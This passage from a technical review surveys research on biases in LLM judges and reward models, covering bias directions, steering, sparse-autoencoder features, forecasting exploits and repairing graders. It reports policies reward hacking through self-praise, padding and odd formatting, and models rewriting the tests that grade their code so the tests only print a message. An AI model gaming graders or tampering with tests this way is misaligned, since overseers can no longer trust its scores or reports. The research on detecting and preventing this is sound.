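It is less certain that all these reactions are unfair. For six of the seven cues, graduate students compared answers with and without the cue and rated their quality as practically equal. But the students saw both versions together and could tell that a note was the only difference, while a judge was given one answer at a time. The published prompts also have a slot for the answer but not for the question. A judge that can't check an answer against its question may have some reason to give weight to poor reviews.

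### Several dimensions, clearer in later layers

Xu and colleagues read activations in three of the judges, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, and give the most detail for Llama. They conclude that each type of bias occupies three to five dimensions. At layer 25, the top direction accounted for 39–47% of the variation in how a cue moved the activations, the top three for 71–79%, and the top five for 84–89%. Describing a bias with a single direction therefore leaves out more than half of the variation.

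The pattern becomes clearer in later layers. The directions from two of the classifiers had a cosine similarity of 0.52 at layer 5 and 0.94 at the last layer. The shifts caused by claims of revision and by notes about extremist authors overlapped at layer 5 but were clearly distinct at layer 25.

Early layers contain enough information to detect a cue. Researchers measure this with the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example with the cue above a random example without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. One classifier reached 0.89 at layer 5, peaked at 0.94 in layers 10 to 15 and fell to 0.87 in the last layer. The cue is easy to detect because it is in the text. Later layers are more informative about how the cue affects the mark.

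The bias directions found in one judge only roughly match those in another. After rotating the three models' activations to match one another as closely as possible, Xu and colleagues found similarities of 0.47–0.62 between directions for the same cue. These similarities are far above chance but well below the agreement between similar methods within one model.

### Steering the score

A bias direction could be a by-product of biased marking and have no influence on the mark. To test this, Xu and colleagues steered Llama by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations at one layer. They chose the layer where biased and ordinary answers were easiest to tell apart, and the strength that moved the marks furthest while keeping almost all outputs valid and disrupting the ranking of answers no more than a written cue would.

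For comparison, they repeated the procedure at the same strength with random directions and with directions for other cues. The table shows how far each intervention moved the distribution of marks, in points:

| Cue | Written cue | Its own direction | Other cues' directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| poor ratings | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| extremist author | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
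| missing citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| no revision | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Random directions had little effect, so the marks did not move simply because something had disturbed the model. If every bias direction were just the axis from which the model reads off its mark, swapping one for another should have made little difference, but it cut the effect by more than half. The swapped directions still did much better than random ones. This suggests that the biases share a component and that each also has a part of its own. (The comparison for missing citations is less clean, because the figure for its own direction comes from a different layer and method.)

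Xu and colleagues also steered in reverse, subtracting the direction for answers that had lost at least two points to a cue. For the three cues they tested, this removed 52–62% of the shift in marks, and 45–54% on pairs they had not used to estimate the direction. About half of the shift remained, although the paper describes the result as restoring fair scores. Subtracting the direction still worked much better than having a language model rewrite the answers to remove the cue, which removed 9–15% of the shift, and it may be a way to repair a grader.

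These experiments show that moving the activations along a bias direction is enough to change the mark. They don't show that a written cue normally changes the mark that way, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a note about poor reviews lowers an answer's mark by two points through some other route. If subtracting the bias direction happens to raise marks by two points, it would restore the original mark without blocking that route. A more direct test would leave the note in the prompt but hold the activations along the bias direction at the value they have without the note. If the mark no longer fell, that would show that the note lowers it through that direction.

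Another reason for caution is that the steering moved marks about twice as far as the written cues did, so it may have pushed the activations beyond anything a real answer would produce. The largest effects also came from the last two layers, where little computation remains before the model outputs its mark. Because the directions come from pairs with large drops in the mark, they may partly represent low marks in general. One could check this by steering with a direction built from answers that deserve lower marks, for example because they contain an error.

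### Predicting which marks are unfair

Xu and colleagues also used the directions to predict which answers would lose at least one point to an unfavourable cue. At every layer of the Llama judge, they measured how far the activations lay along two of the classifier directions. They fitted a logistic regression to these measurements on six benchmarks and tested it on the other three.

On the three unseen benchmarks, the AUC was 0.82. Five other choices of unseen benchmarks gave similar results (0.80–0.83). GPT-4o-mini, asked to predict from the answer's text alone whether a judge would mark it down, reached 0.62 on the original three and 0.63 on the whole test set. A more flexible model with more features did better on familiar benchmarks (0.90 against 0.87) but fell to 0.75 on the unseen ones.

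The gap between 0.82 and 0.63 probably overstates what the bias directions contribute. The regression learned from examples of this judge's behaviour, while GPT-4o-mini had none. Some cues also do far more harm than others, so a text classifier might predict fairly well just by recognizing the type of cue. And a regression that used general summaries of the activations instead of bias directions reached 0.84 on the whole test set, compared with 0.85 for the bias directions. Most of the gain over GPT-4o-mini therefore seems to come from training on the judge's activations, rather than from the bias directions in particular.

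The method estimates whether the judge's mark is lower than it would have been without the cue. It uses activations from just before the judge gives its mark, so it doesn't save the compute needed to run the judge. Xu and colleagues tested it only on Llama-3.1-8B and only on unfavourable cues, so it is unclear whether it would catch the inflated marks that a policy learns to obtain.

### Different biases, different directions

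If biases shared one direction, a single measurement could track all of them. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they do in five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions rather than grading, but the cues were similar to those that bias graders. In one, the user says "I've grown to believe that C is the answer"; in another, the prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers.

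Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly without the cue, and compared cases where the cue made the answer wrong with cases where the answer stayed correct. Their directions therefore have a different meaning from those found by comparing prompts with and without a cue. A direction computed from three sets of questions separated the two kinds of case in a fourth set, with an average AUC of 0.69–0.82 depending on the model. Subtracting it corrected 7–20% of the answers that the cue had made wrong and kept at least 90% of the correct ones. Subtracting a random direction corrected fewer than 5%.

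Each bias had its own direction, and the overlap between them depended on the model. Four of the biases had similarities of 0.72–0.85 with one another in Qwen2.5-7B, but the same four averaged only 0.07 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, the directions for deferring to a user's suggestion and for sticking to an answer the model has supposedly already given were partly opposite (−0.25), even though the two biases look alike from outside.

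The biases were not independent, despite the low similarity between their directions. In a separate test on Llama, a bias's own direction corrected 29.2% of the spoiled answers and directions for other biases corrected 21.9%, compared with 0.8% for a random direction. A developer therefore can't safely infer from the angle between two directions that intervening on one bias will leave the other unchanged.

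All these results come from models that answered immediately with a single letter. In a pilot with step-by-step reasoning, Gupta and colleagues found much weaker directions that were largely unrelated to the ones above. Xu and colleagues also read activations from judges that gave only a number. Maps of this kind may therefore transfer poorly to judges that write out their reasoning before grading.

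### Splitting a reward into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It finds its directions without needing pairs of answers. People can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

Reward models suit this method because their last step is a weighted sum. If the activations before that step are a sum of features, the reward is also a sum, with one term per feature:

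reward ≈ constant + (weight of feature 1 × its activity) + (weight of feature 2 × its activity) + …

Suppose a feature for worked steps has a weight of 0.4 and a feature for repeating the question has a weight of 0.3. If an answer activates them at strengths 3 and 2, they add 1.2 and 0.6 to the reward, so repetition contributes a third of their combined 1.8. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) call such a breakdown a scorecard in *IR3*.

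Their scorecard uses a reconstructed reward instead of the original grader. They assume that a developer has only the policy before and after training, so they infer a reward that would explain the change. Under the formula behind the odds calculation, an answer that training made more likely must have earned a high reward. They therefore train a new network to pick out the trained policy's answer when it is mixed with four from the starting policy. In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81–0.89 with the real ones.

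The scorecard thus describes what the policy appears to have learned to maximize. This is useful when the grader is unavailable, but it can mislead about the grader. If the training algorithm made answers longer independently of the grader's scores, the scorecard would still show length as something the grader had rewarded.

Beigi and colleagues need roughly 100 to 500 known examples of reward hacking to find the features behind it. They flag features whose contribution to the reward on these examples is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. For a policy that had learned to pad its answers, they flagged 22 features, which GPT-4o described as forms of elaboration, restatement, needless caveats or list-like padding. The flagged features detected padded answers with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for a simple rule. The gain is modest, but the method also shows which kind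 of padding raised the reward.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to reward models they had trained on about 102,000 safety-related comparisons. They read the activations three-quarters of the way through the network, where the reward is not yet a simple sum of feature contributions. They ranked 16,384 features by how much each one's activation differed between preferred and rejected answers, rather than by its contribution to the reward. GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety, and 32 passed.

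To check that these features mattered, Shi and colleagues used them to find the 5% of training comparisons in which the preferred answer looked safest. They reversed those comparisons and trained a new 1-billion-parameter reward model. Its score on a safety test fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while its score on ordinary conversation rose slightly, from 89.4 to 91.3. Reversing a random 5% left the safety score at 92.8. The features therefore identify the data the model learns about safety from, although this doesn't prove that they determine its individual scores.

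Feature descriptions can also be misleading. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as representing content that engages in or promotes harmful material, yet the feature was more active in the preferred answers. Perhaps it also responds to refusals that name the harm. A developer who relied on the description alone could misjudge whether the feature raises or lowers the reward.

### Scoring every one-word answer

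A developer can test every possible answer to a prompt when the answers are very short. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) scored every token in the vocabularies of ten reward models as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The method uses only the scores, so it also works on a grader whose internals are hidden.

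It revealed a difference that nobody had planted. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same comparisons, so the difference can't come from the human judgments in them. On 27 positive prompts like this one, the models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. On 27 negative prompts, such as one asking for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. Neither ranking is an error, since these questions have no correct answer.

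Christian and colleagues found the same split in the word probabilities of the original pretrained models. They then trained reward models from both, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Overcoming it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then a similar gap remained between Qwen and the other two.

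Susceptibility to cues seems to have a different origin. In four of the five model families that Gupta and colleagues studied, cues swayed the pretrained model at most 4% as often as they swayed the instruction-tuned version. Qwen was the exception. Developers tracing the source of a grader's biases may therefore have to examine both pretraining and instruction tuning.

Exhaustive scoring quickly becomes impractical as answers get longer. The Llama and Gemma models share about 85,500 tokens, so scoring every pair would take 7.3 billion evaluations for a single prompt. Searches for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens have found similar patterns, but may have missed the highest-scoring answers. Exhaustive scoring could find every one-token answer that a verifier wrongly accepts for a given question, but it can't show whether a grader favours long answers or a paragraph of self-praise.

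### Biases that nobody chose in advance

Most of these methods find only biases that someone has already thought of. Paired answers require researchers to name a feature in advance, and Beigi and colleagues need examples of the hacking they want to find. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without a predefined list, but someone still has to decide which of its thousands of features are improper reasons for a high score.

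*Inside the Unfair Judge* includes a measurement that doesn't depend on the type of bias. The activations for ordinary answers form a fairly tight cluster, and Xu and colleagues measured how far each new answer lay from it. This distance alone predicted unfair marks with an AUC of 0.71, worse than the bias directions but better than GPT-4o-mini's reading of the text. It might help detect biases that nobody has identified yet. But they tested it only on the same seven cues, and an unusually good answer could also lie far from the cluster.

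## Whether a bias map could forecast the exploit

A bias map describes the grader, so a developer can use it to forecast what the policy will exploit only if several conditions hold. The map must include the feature that the policy will exploit, and that feature must raise scores on the training prompts. The policy must produce the feature often enough for training to reinforce it. The map must also stay accurate as training changes the policy's answers.

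### Self-praise as a test case

The best argument that a bias map could forecast the exploit comes from self-praise. Xu and colleagues tried seven favourable cues on their Llama judge, and only the claim of careful revision clearly raised the marks. Several of the policies described earlier learned to vouch for their own answers, which a developer who had seen the map might have expected.

Nobody recorded a prediction in advance, though, so this agreement is not a forecast. Those policies also trained against different graders, such as Qwen3-32B marking with a rubric. The cue on the map is a single sentence about revision, whereas the policies claimed to have met particular criteria or added what looked like an outside evaluator's note. With only seven cues on the map, one match could be a coincidence. The map also omits bullet points and empty strings, both of which policies have exploited.

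Self-praise was also the last exploit to take hold in the planted-bias experiments. Every feature there earned the same bonus, so a map of score effects could not have predicted the order.

How much a feature raises the score depends on the prompt. With the Llama judge, revision claims added 0.41 points on GSM8K's school mathematics and 1.15 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found a larger contrast in Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. Using a list raised the reward by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides but by only 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts. An average over many kinds of prompt can therefore mislead a developer who trains on one kind.

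### From score shifts to a forecast

In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, exposure identified the first exploit in all 12 main runs that had one, while the judge's false-positive rate alone identified it in only 6. A bias map gives the same kind of information as a false-positive rate, so even a perfect map would probably have done no better. But the researchers set each pattern's frequency independently of how readily the judge accepted it. In ordinary training the two can be correlated, for example when a judge accepts a format the policy already uses often, and a map would then do better.

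For a judge that gives marks, the covariance result combines the two kinds of information. When optimization is weak, the change in a feature's rate is proportional to this product:

p(1 − p) × score shift

Here p is the share of the starting policy's answers that have the feature. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the Llama judge's shift is about 0.78 points for a claim of careful revision and 0.16 for slightly longer text. Suppose that 1% of a policy's answers claim careful revision and 20% are slightly longer than they need to be (both figures are invented):

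- revision claims: 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.78 = 0.0077
- longer text: 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.16 = 0.0256

The product is more than three times as large for length as for revision claims, although the map alone would lead a developer to expect the policy to exploit revision claims. In groups of eight answers, 83% would contain both longer and shorter answers, but only 8% would contain a revision claim, so most updates would give the policy no signal about revision claims. With these propensities, the product is larger for length on each of the nine benchmarks, although on some of them length's shift is too small to distinguish from zero. Revision claims would have the larger product only if they appeared in more than about 3.4% of answers.

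The forecast changes under stronger optimization. The odds calculation gives these rates, with β in the same units as the marks:

| KL weight β | Answers with revision claims | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 1% | 20% |
| 1 | 2% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 55% |

As β falls, length is the first to rise by five percentage points, the threshold Lyu and colleagues used for the start of an exploit. But revision claims are the first to reach half of all answers, which is how Deng and colleagues defined onset. Revision claims could therefore become dominant later, provided the policy keeps writing them occasionally. A bias map may be more useful for predicting which exploit dominates at the end of a long run than which one appears first.

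Measuring the missing factor takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy, which is about 5% of what one training run produces and enough to easily distinguish a frequency of 1% from 3.4%. They also found that more frequent patterns took hold more often. In the main runs with four of the judges, patterns that made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples took hold in none of 112 cases, compared with 2 of 112 at 1.2% and 7 of 112 at 4%.

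### Exploits that are on no list

Researchers can calculate the product only for features that someone has thought of. Two recent methods use language models to search for other features, based on a reward model's scores and not its activations.

Wang and colleagues sample answers from several open models, show a language model the answers with their rewards, and ask which features are more common in the high-scoring ones. Another model then edits answers to add or remove each feature. The search keeps features that raise the reward but that Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a proxy for human readers, disfavors. It then generates variations on these features and repeats the process.

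A search of 20 topics found 17 candidate biases in the reward model Skywork-V2-8B, 10 of which passed statistical tests on new prompts. On political questions, the reward model favoured answers with three spaces between words. On questions about made-up events, it favoured answers that quoted a named official without a source. When a language model added false details about such events, the reward rose by 2.52, although Claude preferred the altered answers in only 16% of pairs. One of the ten biases, which favours suggesting that a distressed user speak to a mental health professional, is not clearly a fault.

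The search found the triple spaces indirectly. One sampled answer contained a typing error, so the language model proposed typing errors and then doubled words, both of which lowered the reward. It then proposed extra spaces, which raised the reward. The search can therefore discover features that were not in the original sample, but a policy that never writes triple spaces can't be rewarded for them. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found.

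They also planted biases to see which ones the first stage of the search would miss. That stage did best when a feature appeared in a good share of the sampled answers but not in nearly all of them, which is also when p(1 − p) is large. A developer who sampled from the policy about to be trained would probably get a list weighted towards features that training could reinforce.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to propose the features. The model receives two answers with different rewards and names features that might explain why one scored higher. The researchers add each feature to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one. If the reward rises in the first case and falls in the second, the explanation becomes a positive training example. For one reward model, explanations from a trained 4-billion-parameter explainer passed both tests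 48% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-4o's.

From 50 pairs of answers, He and colleagues derived six candidate exploits, including padding, repeating details from the user's request and adding precise-sounding uncertainty ranges. They did not train a policy to see whether it would learn any of them.

Wang and colleagues searched the activations directly for undesirable sparse-autoencoder features that raise the reward, but their first attempts had less success. Beigi and colleagues' scorecard identifies such features, but it requires an already trained policy, so it can't forecast an exploit, only explain one. For now, searches based on scores look like the better source of candidates. A developer could then use the edited answers to find each candidate's direction in the grader.

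### When training changes the answers

The grader's weights normally stay fixed while the policy trains, so the grader's bias directions don't change, but the answers it grades do. Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on unseen benchmarks with the same kinds of cue, so their results don't show how well the map works on wording that a policy develops during training.

Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's false-positive rate for one string could differ by up to 67 percentage points from its average rate for strings of the same family. A bias direction is also an average, taken over many examples of a cue. Training may favour the wording for which that average is wrong, so a bias map could fail to forecast the exploit.

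An exploit can also change form during a training run. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models write access to the tests that graded their code. From the start, both models tried to rewrite the tests, but they mostly failed because the new tests contained checks that their own code couldn't pass. They went back to solving the problems for about 15 steps, then began rewriting the tests again, this time so that they only printed a message. This is tampering rather than grader bias, but it shows how an early audit can go wrong. The audit would have found frequent attempts that mostly failed, and could have missed the version that later succeeded.

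A developer could check the map during training by taking answers from a checkpoint, removing the mapped feature and grading them again. If the score no longer changes by the amount the map predicts, the forecast needs updating.

### Watching the policy's activations

The policy's activations might reveal an exploit before it appears in the answers. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B to write programs against an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. One loophole was to return an object whose equality check always returns true, whatever the tests compare it with.

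At each checkpoint they showed the model the same tasks and solutions. They asked whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how it might exploit them. Two other models scored the replies. For each of these abilities, the researchers found a direction by comparing the activations that preceded high-scoring and low-scoring replies. These are the approximate steps at which each ability appeared:

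| Ability | In activations | In replies |
|---|---|---|
| judging whether a solution is correct | 22 | 27 |
| predicting the tests' verdict | 43 | 47 |
| explaining an exploit | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking began at about step 164, but a developer could not have used these directions to predict it at step 22. The researchers calculated them from the checkpoint at step 200, when hacking was already common, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. Any model learning to program might also get better at judging whether code is correct, so that signal isn't specific to hacking.

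The replies gave a more practical warning. Among checkpoints that hacked in fewer than 5% of answers, those that did well on all three questions were hacking in 37% of answers 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those that did badly. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes partway through training, the model's explanations of the remaining one improved 12 to 17 steps before the policy concentrated on it. This comes close to forecasting which exploit will appear next, but it relies on questions about known loopholes.

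Wu and Tang derived a direction for taking shortcuts from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming, using the model as it was before training. The direction separated hacking answers from others with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.51–0.57 for directions such as verbosity and formality. It also barely changed during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between the original and trained models. But the signal rose at the same time as hacking, so it detected the behaviour without giving advance warning.

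A developer could also build a monitor using a copy of the model deliberately trained to hack. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one copy only on examples of reward hacking and another on data with no such examples, then trained a classifier to tell their activations apart. They tested the classifier on copies whose fine-tuning data contained 5–90% hacking examples. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.76–0.95 when measured against GPT-4o's judgments. They did not test the monitor on reinforcement learning.

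In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked which features grow first by training one sparse autoencoder on activations from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, taken before and throughout reinforcement learning on mathematics. The features that grew most marked arithmetic symbols, breaks between steps and the edges of formulas, and about 86% of the total growth came in the first 50 steps. Adding these features to the original model raised the share of its answers in the required format from 9% to 60%, close to the 53% that training produced.

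This fits the expectation that training first strengthens habits the policy already has, although it was not an exploit, because the format was part of the task. The autoencoder needs activations from the whole run, so it can't be used to forecast that run. None of these four studies followed a policy as it learned to exploit a bias in a model grader.

### An experiment to settle the question

No study that forecasts an exploit from a map of a grader's activations, and then trains a policy to check, has turned up, though one may exist. The closest is the work of Lyu and colleagues, who based their forecasts on behaviour alone. A similar experiment could test a map:

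1. List candidate features from known biases and automated searches. Find each one's direction in a grader with open weights, and use edited answers to measure its effect on the score for the training prompts.
2. Sample the starting policy on the same prompts and count how often each feature appears.
3. Record which exploit should come first and which might take over later. Make one forecast from the map alone, one from the map combined with the policy's frequencies, and one from a plain audit that combines those frequencies with the measured score shifts and uses no activations.
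4. Train several policies against several graders, and identify exploits with a gold check and detectors that don't use the map.

The plain audit will be hard to beat, because a developer who has edited answers to draw a map can read the score changes from those same answers. To improve on the audit, the map would have to predict the effect of wording that the edited answers don't contain, or reveal a feature that nobody listed. To test the second possibility, one team could plant a bias in the grader without telling the team that draws the map. The mapping team would then run the grader on the policy's own answers and look for features that go with higher marks from the grader but not from the gold check. It should also try a predictor that uses the activations without any bias directions, to check whether the directions add anything.

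Only runs in which the forecasts disagree can show which method is better. If two equally good methods disagree in six runs, the probability that one of them is right every time is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. With five runs it is about 6%. In the main experiment by Lyu and colleagues, only 12 of the 21 runs that combined seeded patterns with hard problems led to an exploit. At that rate, researchers would need about eleven runs with conflicting forecasts to get six that led to an exploit. This would be manageable with small models, since the study's main runs took about five hours each and the whole study took about 242 GPU-hours.

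Predicting when an exploit takes over would need more runs, because Deng and colleagues found that onset varied even with identical settings. Their simulator would be a strong baseline for timing. They plan to release records of 325 training runs, but the loopholes were in test programs, so there are no grader activations to map.

The most informative version of this test would use a judge that gives scores and a policy that already has habits such as padding and self-praise. Existing maps cover features of this kind, but the exposure experiments used seeded strings, so they leave open how well exposure predicts them.

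## Repairing the grader before training

A developer who knows a grader's biases can try to remove them before training a policy. Some repairs edit the grader's activations or its last layer, some retrain it on new comparisons, and some leave it unchanged but add information to its input. A repair can leave part of the bias in place and can damage the grader's ability to recognise good answers. The most convincing test is to train a policy against the repaired grader, which few studies have done.

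### Removing a direction

The simplest edit removes a bias direction's contribution to the score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) applied it to five reward models, four of them recent and strong. They found each direction by averaging the differences between the last-layer activations of paired answers. For each new answer, they measured how far its activations lay along the direction and subtracted that amount.

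In the earlier example with three activations, the bias direction was (0.6, 0, −0.8). The plain answer, (2, 1, 0), had position 1.2 along it, and the answer with the note, (2.3, 1, −0.4), had position 1.7. Subtracting 1.2 times the direction from the plain answer's activations gives (1.28, 1, 0.96). Subtracting 1.7 times the direction from the other answer's activations gives the same three numbers, so both answers now get the same score. Real pairs never match this neatly, because the direction is an average and each pair differs from it a little.

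To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues had a Llama model write short correct, long correct and incorrect answers to GSM8K problems. A reward model with no length bias should pick the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one has 171 words or 477. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, did better when the correct answer was long. Several newer models did worse when it was long, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for a preference for length. The edit shrank the accuracy gap between long and short answers in both cases without lowering accuracy on short ones.

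The length edit also worked on other data. On RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, the correlation between length and the DeBERTa model's reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07. GRPO training is affected more by the correlation among answers to the same prompt. On new GSM8K problems, the average size of that correlation across the five models fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the best of 64 answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

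The reward models also penalised hedging. When the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%, and removing a direction for hedging reduced this penalty. Removing directions for stated confidence had less consistent results. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence label a model preferred ("low", "medium" or "high") and whether the model could identify the correct answer. Removing the confidence directions completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removing them at half strength left the second model's correlation unchanged. A developer therefore has to tune the strength for each grader, using answers already known to be right or wrong.

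The length edit lowered the average RewardBench2 score slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the score was the same when the researchers combined all three edits, for length, hedging and answer position. Their statistical test ruled out only losses of five points or more, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's public ranking. They tested the length edit on best-of-N selection but did not train a policy.

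### Biases that resist a linear edit

The same method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggestion to questions that a reward model could answer correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models preferred the user's answer in 24–63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement could not lower these rates without side effects, such as making the models less likely to prefer the user's answer when it was right.

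Their explanation is that agreement with the user lies along the same direction as information the model uses to recognise good answers. The model can judge whether a long answer is right without using its length. But agreement is a fault only when the user is mistaken, so a repair would have to depend on both the agreement and the correct answer. A single fixed direction can't represent that condition.

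Fein and colleagues put sensitivity to writing style in the same category. They measured how much more probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model than under the other nine in a panel. The correlation between this relative probability and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model. Some styles earned higher rewards and others lower ones. They see no simple edit that would remove the influence of style, because style is mixed up with content and varies with the prompt.

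Correcting some biases may require removing several directions. *HARVE* (2026) describes an edit that removes a set of directions associated with reward hacking from a reward model's last layer. On eight reward models, removing the full set worked better than removing only its style-related part or only its topic-specific part. This fits the earlier finding that each of a judge's biases occupies three to five dimensions.

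### Switching off sparse features

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) targeted a preference for Markdown using sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Llama 3.1 8B. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown, each paired with a copy that had the markup removed. They then looked for features that Markdown activated strongly and consistently, set the top ten to zero and rebuilt the activations from the remaining features. Most of the candidate features were in the first few layers, and one responded to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

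They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles. These are the average shares of pairs in which the models preferred the correct answer:

| Better-formatted answer | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| the correct one | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| neither | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| the incorrect one | 46.2% | 53.5% |

The drop in the first row is mostly because formatting no longer helps the models make the right choice. The second row is a fairer measure of the loss in performance, about one point. The gap between the first and last rows, which measures the effect of formatting, shrank from 41.9 to 29.5 points, so more than two-thirds of the effect remained.

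Sun and colleagues argue that the sparse features are necessary. When they instead subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain activations, overall accuracy fell to 48–60%, close to chance. But they subtracted the same vector at several layers from every answer, with or without Markdown. Unlike the edit by Fein and colleagues, this doesn't cancel the difference between the Markdown and plain versions, and it may push the activations far outside their normal range. Fein and colleagues lost less than a point of accuracy without a sparse autoencoder, although they worked on other biases.

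Features found in one reward model also worked in others from the same Llama family, but they hurt overall accuracy more. When Sun and colleagues applied a Skywork model's features to the other five, all five did better on pairs in which the incorrect answer was better formatted, but four lost overall accuracy. The Tulu 3 reward model lost the most, falling from 66.5% to 60.0%. Using features chosen for Tulu itself instead raised its accuracy to 68.1%. Sun and colleagues did not train a policy against any of the edited models.

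### An edit tested on trained policies

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained policies. They started with a network similar to a sparse autoencoder and reserved one dimension for each feature on a list that included length, confidence and sycophancy. They then found the direction in which the reward model's activations varied with each feature and reduced that direction's influence on the final weighted sum. They chose the strength of reduction that changed scores the most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary comparisons within a set limit.

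The method selects the most important edits for each new set of prompts without needing to know which answers are better. Combining a few edits raised average accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three bias benchmarks. Fine-tuning the same five reward models on pairs with controlled changes to the features raised it by only 2.0, 4.2 and 3.5 points. The 18-point gain still left accuracy at 51%, no better than guessing. At least two of the benchmarks consist of cases where style conflicts with quality, so they can't be used to check whether accuracy falls when good answers are also well presented.

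The autoencoder's own directions were much less useful for the repair than the directions that varied with each feature. When Liu, Miao and colleagues edited along the autoencoder's directions, a single edit gained at most 0.6 points, compared with 6.0 to 15.7 points along the others.

They then used GRPO to train two small policies against the original and edited versions of a reward model built on Mistral 7B. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers:

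| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Needless verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The edited reward model mostly kept Qwen's answers from getting longer and made Llama's shorter than before training, with no real loss of quality. This is good evidence that an edit to a grader can carry over to the policy. But it comes from one reward model, and the ratings covered only overall quality and the faults the edits were meant to reduce, so a policy that had learned to exploit some other bias might have been rated just as highly.

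### Steering against self-preference

A judge's preference for its own writing poses the same difficulty as sycophancy, because the judge's own answer is sometimes the better one. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B compare its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. They then used a panel of three models from other families to decide which summary was better, and sorted the judge's verdicts into three groups based on the panel's decisions.

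They built steering vectors in two ways, by averaging differences in activations and by optimizing a vector to change the verdict. For comparison, they also tried a warning about self-preference in the prompt and fine-tuning with direct preference optimization. A good repair would reverse all the verdicts in the first column and none in the other two:

| Repair | Wrongly chose its own | Rightly chose its own | Rightly chose the other |
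|---|---|---|---|
| warning in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| optimized vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| averaged vector, authors named | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| optimized vector, authors named | 23% | 78% | 83% |

Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the biased verdicts, but they also reversed 47–93% of the verdicts in which the judge had rightly chosen its own summary. The averaged vectors seem to push the judge towards the other summary whether or not it is better. If the three groups were equally large, the judge would be right 67% of the time before any repair, 61–67% with the three strongest vectors, and 77% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have done less damage because it used examples of all three kinds of verdict.

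Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference involves several directions or a nonlinear pattern. They tested one judge on one kind of task and did not train a policy, so the 97% figure is weak evidence of how useful the steered judge would be as a grader.

### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

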